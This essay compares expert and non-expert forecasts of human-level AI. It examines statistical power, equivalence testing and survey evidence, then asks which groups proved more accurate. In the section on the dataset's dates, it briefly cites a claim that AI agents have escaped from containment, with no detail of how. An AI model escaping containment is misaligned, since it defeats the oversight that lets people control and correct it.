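The commenter thought that random fluctuation strengthened Armstrong's case. It does in one respect, because a bump at 50 years isn't good evidence of expertise if chance could easily have produced it. But chance can also make the graphs of two different groups look alike when each bar holds only a few predictions. Dividing 33 predictions into five-year bars up to 75 years, plus one bar for everything later, leaves about two per bar. Another commenter suggested an error bar of √*N* on a count of *N* as a rule of thumb, so a bar with four predictions is uncertain by about two.

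### What a test could have detected

When a comparison finds no difference, how much we can conclude depends on its statistical power, the probability that the test would detect a difference of a given size if one existed. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100, which left them a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

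Such mistakes can be harmful. Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five found a statistically significant benefit, but all 24 together showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. The lack of significance in most of the trials long delayed recognition of the main drug's value.

The 2012 paper gives enough figures for a similar check, taking its labels at face value. Among the predictions labelled expert, 21 of 62 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, against 13 of 33 (39%) of the rest. The difference is −5.5 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much such a difference typically varies by chance from one sample to another, is

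√(0.339 × 0.661 / 62 + 0.394 × 0.606 / 33) = 0.104

or 10.4 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. Here it runs from −26 to +15 points. Experts may favour that period much less often than non-experts, or a good deal more often.

This interval partly addresses Armstrong's worry about false certainty. Reporting only "no significant difference" might well have misled readers, but they would have seen from an interval 41 points wide how little the data could establish.

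The same check is harder for the average dates, which neither paper reports, but the size of the groups and their spread are enough to work out how large a gap a test could have found. Armstrong and colleagues gave standard deviations of 26 and 27 years after leaving out the dates beyond 2100, which leaves 59 expert and 29 non-expert predictions. With a spread of 26 years in both groups, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

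26 × √(1/59 + 1/29) = 5.9 years

A test at the usual 5% level declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 11.6 years. Suppose the true gap is 15 years. If researchers could collect many datasets of this size, the observed gaps would scatter around 15 with a standard deviation of 5.9, and about 72% of them would exceed 11.6. In general,

power ≈ Φ(true gap / standard error − 1.96)

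where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal, bell-shaped distribution that lies below *x* standard deviations from its centre.

If the true gap were 10 years, the test would have only a 40% chance of detecting it. Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power, which this dataset reaches only when the gap is about 16.5 years, or 64% of the standard deviation. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), a study of how well AI agents pool information in markets, reports alongside its null results that its design could detect an effect of communication as small as about 7% of the standard deviation, so finding no such effect is informative.

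The 2012 dataset still had a 92% chance of revealing a 20-year gap. If Armstrong and Sotala had calculated the averages from correctly labelled data and found them equal, the 95% interval for the difference would have run from about −12 to +12 years. That would have been decent evidence against a 20-year gap, but not a 10-year one.

The estimates of spread are no more precise. The usual method for comparing two standard deviations gives a 95% interval of about 0.76 to 1.46 for the non-experts' spread divided by the experts'. The non-experts' spread could therefore be anywhere from about a quarter smaller than the experts' to nearly half larger. The standard deviations of 26 and 27 look like strong evidence of equality mainly because they appear without a margin of error.

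Many statisticians distrust power calculations made after a study is over. Schmidt (2025), in *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis*, explains that such a calculation only restates the test result if it uses the difference the study observed. He compares two medical estimates that each have a power of 7% by that method. One is compatible with anything from a large benefit to a large harm, while the other puts the effect within 1% of zero. The calculations for the 2012 dataset avoid this problem because they use hypothetical gaps of 10 or 15 years. Schmidt would still prefer a confidence interval for judging a finished study, and he is right, but the interval has to be centred on the gap between the average dates, and those averages still need to be calculated from the spreadsheet.

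### Repeated authors, distant dates and wrong labels

The power figures assume that the predictions are independent, that the two groups have the same spread, that this spread is 26 years, and that the groups' averages vary from sample to sample in roughly a normal distribution. The 26-year figure may be too pessimistic, because part of it comes from people having written in different decades. If times to AI had a spread of only 20 years, a test comparing them would reach 80% power at a gap of just under 13 years. Problems with the other assumptions mostly make a difference harder to detect.

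The predictions are not independent, because some people made several of them. In the discussion under Armstrong's post, Sotala described testing whether people predict AI within their own lifetimes. He repeated the analysis with only each person's earliest prediction, which cut the number of predictions from 66 to 46. If the number of dates up to 2100 fell from 88 by the same proportion, about 41 expert and 20 non-expert predictions would remain, and the standard error would rise from 5.9 to 7.1 years.

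The calculation assumes that repeat predictions by the same person add no information, which is a little too strict because people sometimes change their minds. But it also ignores how predictors influence one another. Futurists who read the same books and argue on the same mailing lists are not fully independent either.

Very distant dates cause a different problem. They distort averages so much that AI Impacts calls the averages in its edition of the dataset "fairly meaningless". Suppose the other 32 non-expert dates averaged 2040, with a spread of 27 years. Adding Armstrong's own prediction of 2207 would move the average five years later and raise the spread to 39 years. That five-year shift is as large as some of the differences the comparison was meant to find.

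Leaving out the dates beyond 2100 avoids this, but it discards data on which the groups might really differ. Three of the 62 expert predictions and four of the 33 non-expert predictions go past 2100. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that a random shuffle of the labels would divide these seven dates at least as unevenly. This *p*-value is about 0.23, so chance could easily explain the difference, but seven dates are also too few to rule out a real one. If keeping all 95 dates raises the spread of both groups to 40 years, the chance of detecting a 15-year gap in the averages falls from 72% to 41%.

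A better option is a rank test, which puts all the predictions in order and checks whether one group tends to come earlier. Armstrong's date of 2207 then counts only as one of the latest, and changing it to 2500 would make no difference. With such lopsided data, a rank test might well detect more than a comparison of averages, so the figures here don't limit what other tests could find. They do show that comparing averages can't be expected to give a reliable answer.

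Wrong labels reduce power further. With the illustrative error rates used earlier, they shrink a true gap of 15 years to 9. The table shows the probability of detecting a gap in each situation. The last two columns each differ from the published comparison in only one way.

| True gap in average dates | Groups as published | One prediction per person | Labels partly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 13% | 10% | 7% |
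| 10 years | 40% | 29% | 17% |
| 15 years | 72% | 56% | 33% |
| 20 years | 92% | 81% | 53% |

A true gap of 15 years would therefore have about a one-in-three chance of being detected with those labels. The milder error rates based on Grace's examples, which shrink the gap to 11 years, raise that chance to about 45%. Allowing for both the repeated authors and the illustrative labelling errors lowers it to about one in four.

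So the commenter's prediction of a null result was probably correct, but a null result would have been fairly likely even if experts and non-experts differed by a decade or more. Another commenter in the same discussion put the conclusion better, writing that failing to find a way of picking out experts is weak to moderate evidence, not strong evidence, that there are none.

### The same standard for the correction

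Grace and Armstrong judged the four professional groups by eye too. Neither reported a test, and these groups are even smaller than those in the 2012 paper.

If profession made no difference, about 36% of each group should put AI 10 to 25 years away. The expected counts would then be 4.7 AGI researchers, 8.0 other AI researchers, 5.4 futurists and 2.9 others. The inferred counts are 7, 6, 7 and 1. A chi-squared test takes the difference between the inferred and expected counts, both inside and outside that range for each group, squares it, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results. The total is 5.2. With four groups, chance alone produces a total at least that large about 16% of the time.

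The chi-squared test is an approximation that becomes unreliable when expected counts are below about five, as two of them are here. An exact test is better and gives a *p*-value of about 0.175. By either test, the differences between the four professions are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The difference between the two kinds of researcher does not reach that standard either. The 95% interval for the difference between their shares, 54% and 27%, runs from about −6 to +59 percentage points, and an exact test gives a *p*-value of 0.16. AI Impacts' other measure, an 18-year gap between median dates, comes from similarly small groups of 13 AGI researchers and 16 other AI researchers. If their dates have a standard deviation of 26 years, a comparison of averages would need a true gap of about 27 years to reach 80% power.

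The largest difference appears when all researchers and futurists are counted as experts. 18% of experts and 50% of everyone else then put AI more than 75 years away, and an exact test gives a *p*-value of 0.07. But four ways of defining an expert produced eight differences, and testing the largest of eight will give a *p*-value that low much more often than 7% of the time.

These tests don't show that the professions agree, either. With 13 people in one group and 8 in another, a test would miss most differences of a plausible size. Sorting predictions by whether they fall between 10 and 25 years also discards a lot of information, since a prediction of 26 years counts the same as one of 150. The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers may well be real, but the 2012 dataset is too small to establish it.

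Very small groups can show a difference if it is consistent enough. AI Impacts found that the predicted wait for AI was shorter than the dataset's median of 30 years in all six predictions made before 1980. If each prediction had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. That is stronger evidence than anything in the comparison of professions, provided that nobody chose 1980 as the cut-off after noticing the pattern. AI Impacts gave no such figure for the professions, but it warned that the data on futurists and others were noisy.

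This doesn't affect the main point of Grace's correction, which rests on what the column contains, not on a significance test. But the tests weaken the impression that sorting the dataset properly proves the opposite of the 2012 finding.

### How to show that two groups agree

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. If they don't, the assumption may be true or the sample may be too small. Showing that experts and non-experts predict the same dates therefore requires a different kind of test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) reports that the phrase "no effect" appeared in 108 articles in one psychology journal, almost always based on a non-significant result.

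Lakens recommends that the researcher first decide on the smallest difference that would matter, called the equivalence margin, and assume that the true difference is at least that large. The researcher then runs two tests of this assumption, one for a large difference in each direction. If both tests reject it, the researcher can say that the groups are equivalent for practical purposes. This means checking that a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the groups lies entirely inside the margin.

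Lakens's example is an experiment in which people who had seen organic food made harsher moral judgements. A replication with 184 participants found group averages of 5.25 and 5.22 on a seven-point scale. The researchers had set a margin of 0.384 points, based on what the original study could have detected, and could reject any effect larger than that. This conclusion was much more informative than saying that the difference was not significant.

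The method can also produce a result that establishes neither a difference nor equivalence, as it does for the 2012 comparison of shares. The 90% interval for that comparison runs from −23 to +12 percentage points. It includes zero, so it doesn't establish a difference, and it would establish equivalence only if a difference of 23 points didn't matter.

Choosing the margin requires judgement about the subject. For back pain, according to *Making 'null effects' informative*, researchers use 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, because that is the point at which patients start to say they feel slightly better. AI timelines have no comparable standard. Ten years seems reasonable when people typically put AI about thirty years away, though someone planning a career or a research budget might care about a difference of five. The researcher has to fix the margin before seeing the predicted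 dates, because otherwise it is easy to pick one just wide enough to include the result.

The margin then determines the sample. For two groups of equal size, Lakens gives the number needed in each as

*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²

where *d* is the margin divided by the standard deviation, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ are 1.645 and 1.28 for a 5% error rate and 80% power. With a margin of 10 years and a spread of 26, *d* is 0.385 and *n* is about 116. Detecting a true gap of 10 years with an ordinary test takes slightly fewer, about 106 in each group. Showing equivalence to within five years would take about 460, because halving the margin quadruples the sample.

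With 59 and 29 predictions, the 90% interval extends 9.7 years on either side of the observed gap. To show that the groups' averages differ by less than ten years, the observed averages would have had to be within a few months of each other. That would happen less than 5% of the time even if experts and non-experts held exactly the same views. So the 2012 dataset had a fair chance of revealing a large difference, but almost no chance of showing agreement to within a decade.

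Collecting more published predictions would hardly have solved this in 2012, because six decades of them had yielded only 33 that Armstrong and Sotala counted as non-expert. To get over a hundred independent answers from each group, researchers have to survey people who have never published a prediction.

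## What larger surveys found when both groups were asked

A survey avoids several weaknesses of the 2012 dataset. Everyone answers the same question within a few weeks, so nobody has to compare a date from 1965 with one from 2010 or guess which year "within thirty years" means. Each person counts once, and the researchers assign people to groups before seeing any dates. But some people don't reply, and their views may differ from those of the people who do.

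### Researchers and website readers in 2017

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at UNSW Sydney, ran the survey closest to the comparison Armstrong and Sotala had in mind. For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), he asked experts and non-experts the same questions between 20 January and 5 February 2017. The experts were 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 101 people in robotics, either authors at a leading conference or fellows of a professional society. The non-experts were 548 readers of The Conversation, a website that publishes news and opinion from universities.

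He asked when computers would match an ordinary person in most professions, a level of ability he called high-level machine intelligence. Respondents chose the years by which they would put the chance at 10%, 50% and 90%. These are the medians:

| Chance of high-level machine intelligence | AI authors | Robotics experts | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
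| 90% | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |

The AI authors expected to wait 44 years for a 50% chance, and the readers expected to wait 22. Walsh reports no significance test for the dates, but chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap this large. If the dates had the same 26-year spread as the 2012 dataset, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' averages would be about 2 years, compared with 6 in 2012. Even if the spread were three times as large, a gap of more than 20 years would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

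Before giving dates, respondents marked which of 70 occupations they thought were at risk of automation within two decades. The 473 readers in this part of the analysis marked 36.5 on average, the AI authors 31.1 and the robotics experts 29.0. Gaps as large as those between the readers and each expert group would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Yet the standard deviations were almost the same, at 10.9, 10.8 and 10.1. Armstrong and colleagues had compared standard deviations to argue that experts and non-experts predict alike.

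Walsh doesn't report how much people's dates differed, but the 10% and 90% medians give a rough idea of how sure people were. The two medians are 34 years apart for readers and 74 for AI authors, so the readers seem to have been more confident as well as earlier. The exact figure of 74 is uncertain because the last year on offer was 2100, followed by "after 2100" and "never", so the experts' 90% median of 2109 must depend on how he treated those two answers. We can safely conclude that fewer than half of the experts chose 2100 or earlier for a 90% chance.

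The readers are the weak point of the design. They found the survey through an article about a computer program that had just beaten some of the world's top poker players. The article also discussed a well-known report on how many jobs computers could take over, and invited readers to take part in the survey. Reading it may well have led them to name earlier dates, and people bored by the subject would not have clicked. Walsh describes the readers as young, affluent and well educated (85% have a degree), but this description is of the website's whole readership, not the people who answered.

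He also assumed that most of the readers were not experts, which is reasonable. Any AI researchers among them would probably have narrowed the gap, so their presence can't explain it.

The date question also came last, because Walsh wanted to start with easy questions so that people would not give up. All the groups saw the same order, but if marking an occupation as at risk of automation inclines people to name an early date for consistency, this would have most affected the readers, who marked the most occupations. It could also explain some of the correlation he found between marking many occupations and expecting AI soon.

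His survey is therefore good evidence that people who follow AI news and like answering questions about it expected human-level AI much sooner than AI researchers did, but weaker evidence about what everyone else expected.

### Differences among experts

Walsh took his definition from Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, who had polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013:

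| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 |

The AGI researchers predicted the earliest date, 8 to 10 years before the other groups. They made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who answered, and the median for all 170 respondents was 2040, the same as theirs. Their high response rate considerably influenced the poll's overall "expert" forecast.

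Standard deviations within the groups range from 110 years for the most-cited authors to 200 years for the Greek researchers, but they are hard to interpret. Respondents could enter any year up to 5000, and in groups this small a few distant dates can produce standard deviations that large.

The AGI researchers' median was 2040. Walsh's readers, asked practically the same question four years later, gave 2039. An analyst who used the AGI conferences to represent experts and the website to represent non-experts would have found that the two groups gave almost the same date. If the analyst had used Walsh's AI authors as the experts instead, the readers' date would have been 22 years earlier than the experts'.

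### The American public in 2018

In 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation then based in Oxford. The following year they published the respondents' timeline predictions in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*. They defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can perform almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task.

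The median respondent gave this a 54% chance by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Zhang and Dafoe also fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, which put the 50% point in 2026. Grace and colleagues had used the same method with AI researchers in 2016 and got 2061. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and combining the curves both require judgement, so neither year is as exact as it looks. But the public's 54% by 2028 doesn't depend on a curve, and it is clearly far more optimistic than the researchers' forecast.

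The wording accounts for some of the 35-year gap. The researchers were predicting a harder achievement, unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. GovAI doubts that the wording matters much, but neither of its two reasons is convincing.

Differing definitions could explain the gap between experts and non-experts, since Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that wording made a larger difference among researchers. Those asked when machines could do every task gave a 50% chance by 2047, while those asked when every occupation would be automated gave a 50% chance by 2116, although a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every job.

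The other reason is a pilot survey in July 2017, in which Americans gave human-level AI a 44% chance by 2027. GovAI says the pilot used the researchers' definition, but the wording it prints, about computers that "operate with the intelligence of an average human being", is no stricter than the main survey's. The pilot suggests that the public's optimism was not a fluke, but it doesn't show how much later the public's dates would have been with the researchers' definition.

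The question format may have made the gap look smaller. Zhang and Dafoe named years and asked for probabilities. When Grace and colleagues did this with half of their respondents in 2023, the 50% date was 34 years away, compared with 17 when they named probabilities and asked for years. If the public reacts like researchers, asking for years would have produced even earlier dates. But people who have never thought about a subject often answer "about 50%" when they have no idea. Anyone who gave that answer for 2028 would have had to give higher figures for 2038 and 2068, and would look like an optimist.

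A comparison within the public survey avoids these difficulties because every respondent saw the same wording. The 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering gave median probabilities of 50% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 73% by 2068, compared with 54%, 70% and 88% for the rest. For 2028, the middle half of answers ran from 30% to 70% in both groups. Those with such a degree disagreed more about 2068, with the middle half of their answers running from 50% to 97%, compared with 70% to 98% for the rest.

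As in Walsh's results, people with more training were more cautious, but the gap was much smaller. An engineering degree gives much less expertise in AI than a career in AI research does.

### Where expert medians stand now

The expert predictions from those surveys are now outdated. Grace and colleagues found that in 2016, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2061. That year hardly changed in 2022, when it was 2060, but it fell to 2047 in October 2023.

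The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel provides a more recent figure. Its panellists predicted when most of the panel would agree that a commercially available AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80%. If it does happen, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, and their median date was 2047.

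People can easily leave out the condition when they quote the 2050 date. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional date is about 2057. This calculation treats the panel's medians as one person's estimates, but it shows roughly how much the condition matters.

People who volunteer for AI forecasting predict much earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in the previous year's online survey gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. That definition is at least as demanding as the panel's, so the 20-year difference probably comes more from who took part than from the wording. An "expert median" is meaningless without a description of the experts, and it can become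 outdated quickly, as the 13-year fall between 2022 and 2023 shows.

Experts' employers may also matter, though the evidence is mixed. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found academics more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* compared the answers of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The two results are compatible, since only 20 of the panel's 76 industry respondents worked for one of five leading AI companies.

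### The public since 2024

The same panel includes about 1,400 members of the public, weighted to represent the United States. They mostly expect slower progress than experts do. In the first three rounds of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the public's median answer implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of comparable forecasts and more in 21%.

For one question from spring 2026, panellists predicted when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person at least eight hours. The question used a benchmark from the evaluation group METR, which rates AI systems by how long their tasks would take a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The public's median was seven years later than the experts', the opposite of what Walsh found. Completing an eight-hour programming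 task is a much narrower achievement than human-level AI, but the forecasts show how the groups view the speed of progress.

In another recent survey, the groups hardly differed, though the public was slightly more inclined to expect fast progress. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked respondents between October 2025 and February 2026 for the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Superforecasters gave it 12.6% on average, economists 14.0% and the public 18.1%.

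People within each group disagreed far more than the group averages differed. For the slow scenario, the averages for economists, superforecasters and the public were all between 38.6% and 45.0%, while the middle half of AI specialists' answers ranged from 16.5% to 60%. The spread of answers was also similar across groups, so knowing which group a person belongs to helps little in guessing their answer. For the rapid scenario, the middle half of answers ranged from 5% to 20% among AI specialists and from 5% to 25% among the public.

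Neither group was a typical sample. Of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues invited, 147 completed the survey, about 3%. The 401 members of the public had agreed to take part for $30 or $40. The questionnaire took participants eight hours on average and included background information and historical data. People who study the same material for that long may end up with more similar views than experts and the public normally have.

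*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about a different event, the arrival of AI that can feel and perceive from a first-person point of view. Among respondents who named a year by which this had a 50% chance of happening, the median was 2050 in both groups. A rank test that also included respondents who answered in the other format found no significant difference between the groups (*p* = 0.38).

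Although the medians were identical, the public's answers varied more, with a standard deviation of 463 years compared with 207 among researchers. The public also gave a higher median chance that such an AI will never exist, at 25% compared with 10% among researchers. These two differences may be related, because respondents who had to name a year could not answer "never", so some sceptics may have entered a very distant one.

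The dates given for AI with subjective experience can't be used as dates for human-level AI. Researchers were more likely than the public to believe that AI could match people at various tasks without any subjective experience, so the two groups would relate the two events differently. Comparing medians is also not enough, because Dreksler and colleagues found the same median date in two groups that disagreed about whether AI would ever have subjective experience.

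### Earlier or later than the experts

The direction of the gap between outsiders and experts changes from one survey to the next:

| Survey | Outsiders | What they dated | Outsiders' median compared with experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh, 2017 | Readers of an article about AI | Machines that can do most professions | 22 years earlier |
| GovAI, 2018, set beside Grace and colleagues, 2016 | American public | Machines that can do almost all tasks (public) or every task (researchers) | 35 years earlier |
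| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | American public | AI with subjective experience | Same year |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | American public | AI that can do eight-hour software tasks | 7 years later |

In the compiled dataset, too, the "others" predicted later dates than the experts. Many of these non-experts had probably given a date only because an interviewer asked, whereas Walsh's readers had chosen to read about AI and then to answer questions about it.

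Suppose experts expect AI in 2060, people who follow the subject for fun expect it in 2040, and people who rarely think about it expect it in 2090. A survey attached to a technology article would then find that non-experts expect AI 20 years earlier than experts do, while a survey of historians might find that non-experts expect it 30 years later. A sample with the right mix of enthusiasts and sceptics would match the experts exactly.

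The choice of outsiders can't explain everything, though. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents and the public members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel were both meant to represent Americans, yet the first group predicted far earlier dates than the experts and the second predicted later ones. The surveys were eight years apart, and experts brought their own dates forward in that time. The 2018 survey also asked people to imagine a machine that could do nearly everything, while the 2026 survey asked them to predict a measured quantity from a known starting point, since the best AI system at the time could handle tasks of about an hour and a half. Members of the public may expect faster progress when a question is distant and abstract than when they have to predict how quickly a particular number will rise. Testing that would require asking the same members of the public both kinds of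 question, alongside researchers, in the same month.

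## Were experts more accurate?

Which group's predictions were more accurate depends on the year human-level AI arrives, and people now disagree about whether it already has. Even without that year, the 2012 dataset provides a little evidence about accuracy. Forecasts of nearer milestones provide more, because many can now be checked and some allow a direct comparison of AI specialists with outsiders.

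### Same waiting times, different errors

Two groups that name the same calendar dates are equally accurate, but the 2012 histograms show time to AI, which leaves room for a difference. Suppose experts and outsiders each make one prediction in 1970 and one in 2010, and AI arrives in 2030:

| | Said in 1970 | Said in 2010 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | "60 years" (2030) | "20 years" (2030) | 0 and 0 years |
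| Outsiders | "20 years" (1990) | "60 years" (2070) | 40 and 40 years |

Each group predicted one wait of 20 years and one of 60, so their histograms are identical. But the experts had the right year both times, while the outsiders' predictions were both off by 40 years.

The experts have the lower mean squared error whatever year AI arrives. Both groups' dates average 2030, but every expert says 2030, while the outsiders' dates have a standard deviation of 40 years. That spread makes the outsiders' mean squared error higher by 40², or 1,600. Real groups are unlikely to swap their answers so neatly, but any histogram that pools six decades of waiting times can hide this kind of difference.

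The fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 are little help in judging whether experts were more accurate. Every prediction that came due by then failed, because human-level AI had not arrived. The failure rate was therefore 100% for both experts and non-experts, as it would have been for any two groups, however good their judgement. Counting the failures in each group would only show which had made more short-term predictions.

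Such a count would also miss the predictions that were too late, which can be less accurate than those that were too early. If AI arrives in 2030, someone who said in 1980 that it would take 25 years was wrong by 25 years, while someone who said 200 years was wrong by 150.

Among predictions made before 2000 in AI Impacts' edition of the dataset, the median date for human-level AI was 1988 for AI researchers and 2031 for futurists. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2009, the midpoint between those dates, so the futurists' median will be closer no matter when it arrives. But both groups are tiny, and many of the researchers wrote in the field's first years. A futurist writing in the 1990s knew about decades of disappointment that a researcher writing in 1960 could not have foreseen, so the difference may reflect when the predictions were made as much as who made them.

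### The dataset's dates in December 2026

At least half of the dates that Armstrong assigned are 2030 or earlier, so much of the dataset is now due or nearly due. AI has also achieved some things that people once thought were distant. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write that language models became able to do mathematical research in 2026, and can produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, Brune and van Erven (2026) list the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and the Riemann hypothesis, about prime numbers, among the problems resolved that year with substantial help from AI. Both are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.

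In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate how hard it is to predict an insight. They noted that mathematicians rarely try to predict when a major problem will be solved, and argued that any such estimate would need very wide error bars.

People dispute whether all this amounts to human-level AI. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years earlier he and his sceptical colleagues would have named certain events as the time to panic, such as AI agents escaping from containment or solving Millennium Prize Problems. Those events have now happened, and he is impatient with people who respond to each one by naming a new test. His argument is about how seriously to take AI, but it applies equally to the label "human-level". Anyone who would have accepted these achievements as proof in 2006 should explain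 why they don't accept them now.

AI's abilities are uneven, and an outstanding result in mathematics doesn't guarantee competence elsewhere. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster's August check on ten things that AI would probably not do that year, reports that one model finished the video game Pokémon Red for the first time in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months. A newer model finished a similar game in June in about 50 hours, not far from a ten-year-old's pace. The wider economy has also changed less than one might expect. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found no large effects on GDP or employment by October.

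Expert opinion already varied very widely earlier in 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the main AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a conditional date of 2050 for a demanding definition of AGI.

The definition also determines which group in the 2012 dataset was closer. The table shows how far each group's median, for predictions made since 2000, lies from three possible arrival dates: 2026, for someone who thinks human-level AI is already here; 2050, the panel's date; and 2116, the median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers for machines that can do every occupation.

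| If human-level AI arrives in | AGI researchers (2033) | Other AI researchers (2051) | Futurists (2030) | Others (2101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 7 years | 25 years | 4 years | 75 years |
| 2050 | 17 years | 1 year | 20 years | 51 years |
| 2116 | 83 years | 65 years | 86 years | 15 years |

A different group comes closest under each definition. In the first and last rows, the closest and furthest groups are both non-experts, so splitting the predictions into expert and non-expert would miss most of the variation. The groups are also very small.

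Which of two groups was more accurate depends on whether human-level AI arrives before or after the midpoint between their median predictions. For AGI researchers and other AI researchers, that midpoint is 2042, so the AGI researchers, whose median was earlier, were closer if it arrives before then. If it has already arrived, all four groups' medians were too late, whereas the predictions that had failed by 2012 were all too early.

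### Superforecasters against AI specialists

Forecasts about narrower events are easier to score, because people can agree on what happened. The best direct comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall.

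*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, an accompanying article by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports differences in accuracy in standard deviations, where a gap of one is large compared with how much individual forecasters vary. The most accurate group of participants outscored the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, and the difference was not statistically significant. A separate sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is like falling from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

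Outsiders with a record of good forecasting matched the specialists' accuracy, while educated outsiders without one did far worse. This is the clearest evidence that "non-expert" is too broad a category.

The overall tie conceals a difference on AI. For three benchmarks and one competition, the institute reports how much probability each group gave to what AI achieved:

| Achievement | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
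|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. Results should exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's median forecast about half the time. If the percentages are the chances forecasters gave to a result at least as good as the actual one, a well-calibrated forecaster's percentages should therefore average about 50% over many questions. The specialists averaged about 25% and the superforecasters about 10%.

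Four questions are not much evidence, and these are closer to one observation than to four independent ones. Three involve mathematics wholly or partly, and all four depend on how quickly language models improved in the same three years. Anyone more optimistic about that trend would have done better on every question in the table.

The climate questions suggest caution about the AI specialists' advantage. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast had been $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among climate specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and climate specialists 0.60 million. In both AI and climate, the specialists expected more of the technology than the superforecasters did. AI then beat expectations and climate technology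 fell short, so similar optimism made the AI specialists more accurate than the superforecasters and the climate specialists less accurate. The AI specialists may have understood AI better, but simple optimism about their own field would have produced the same pattern.

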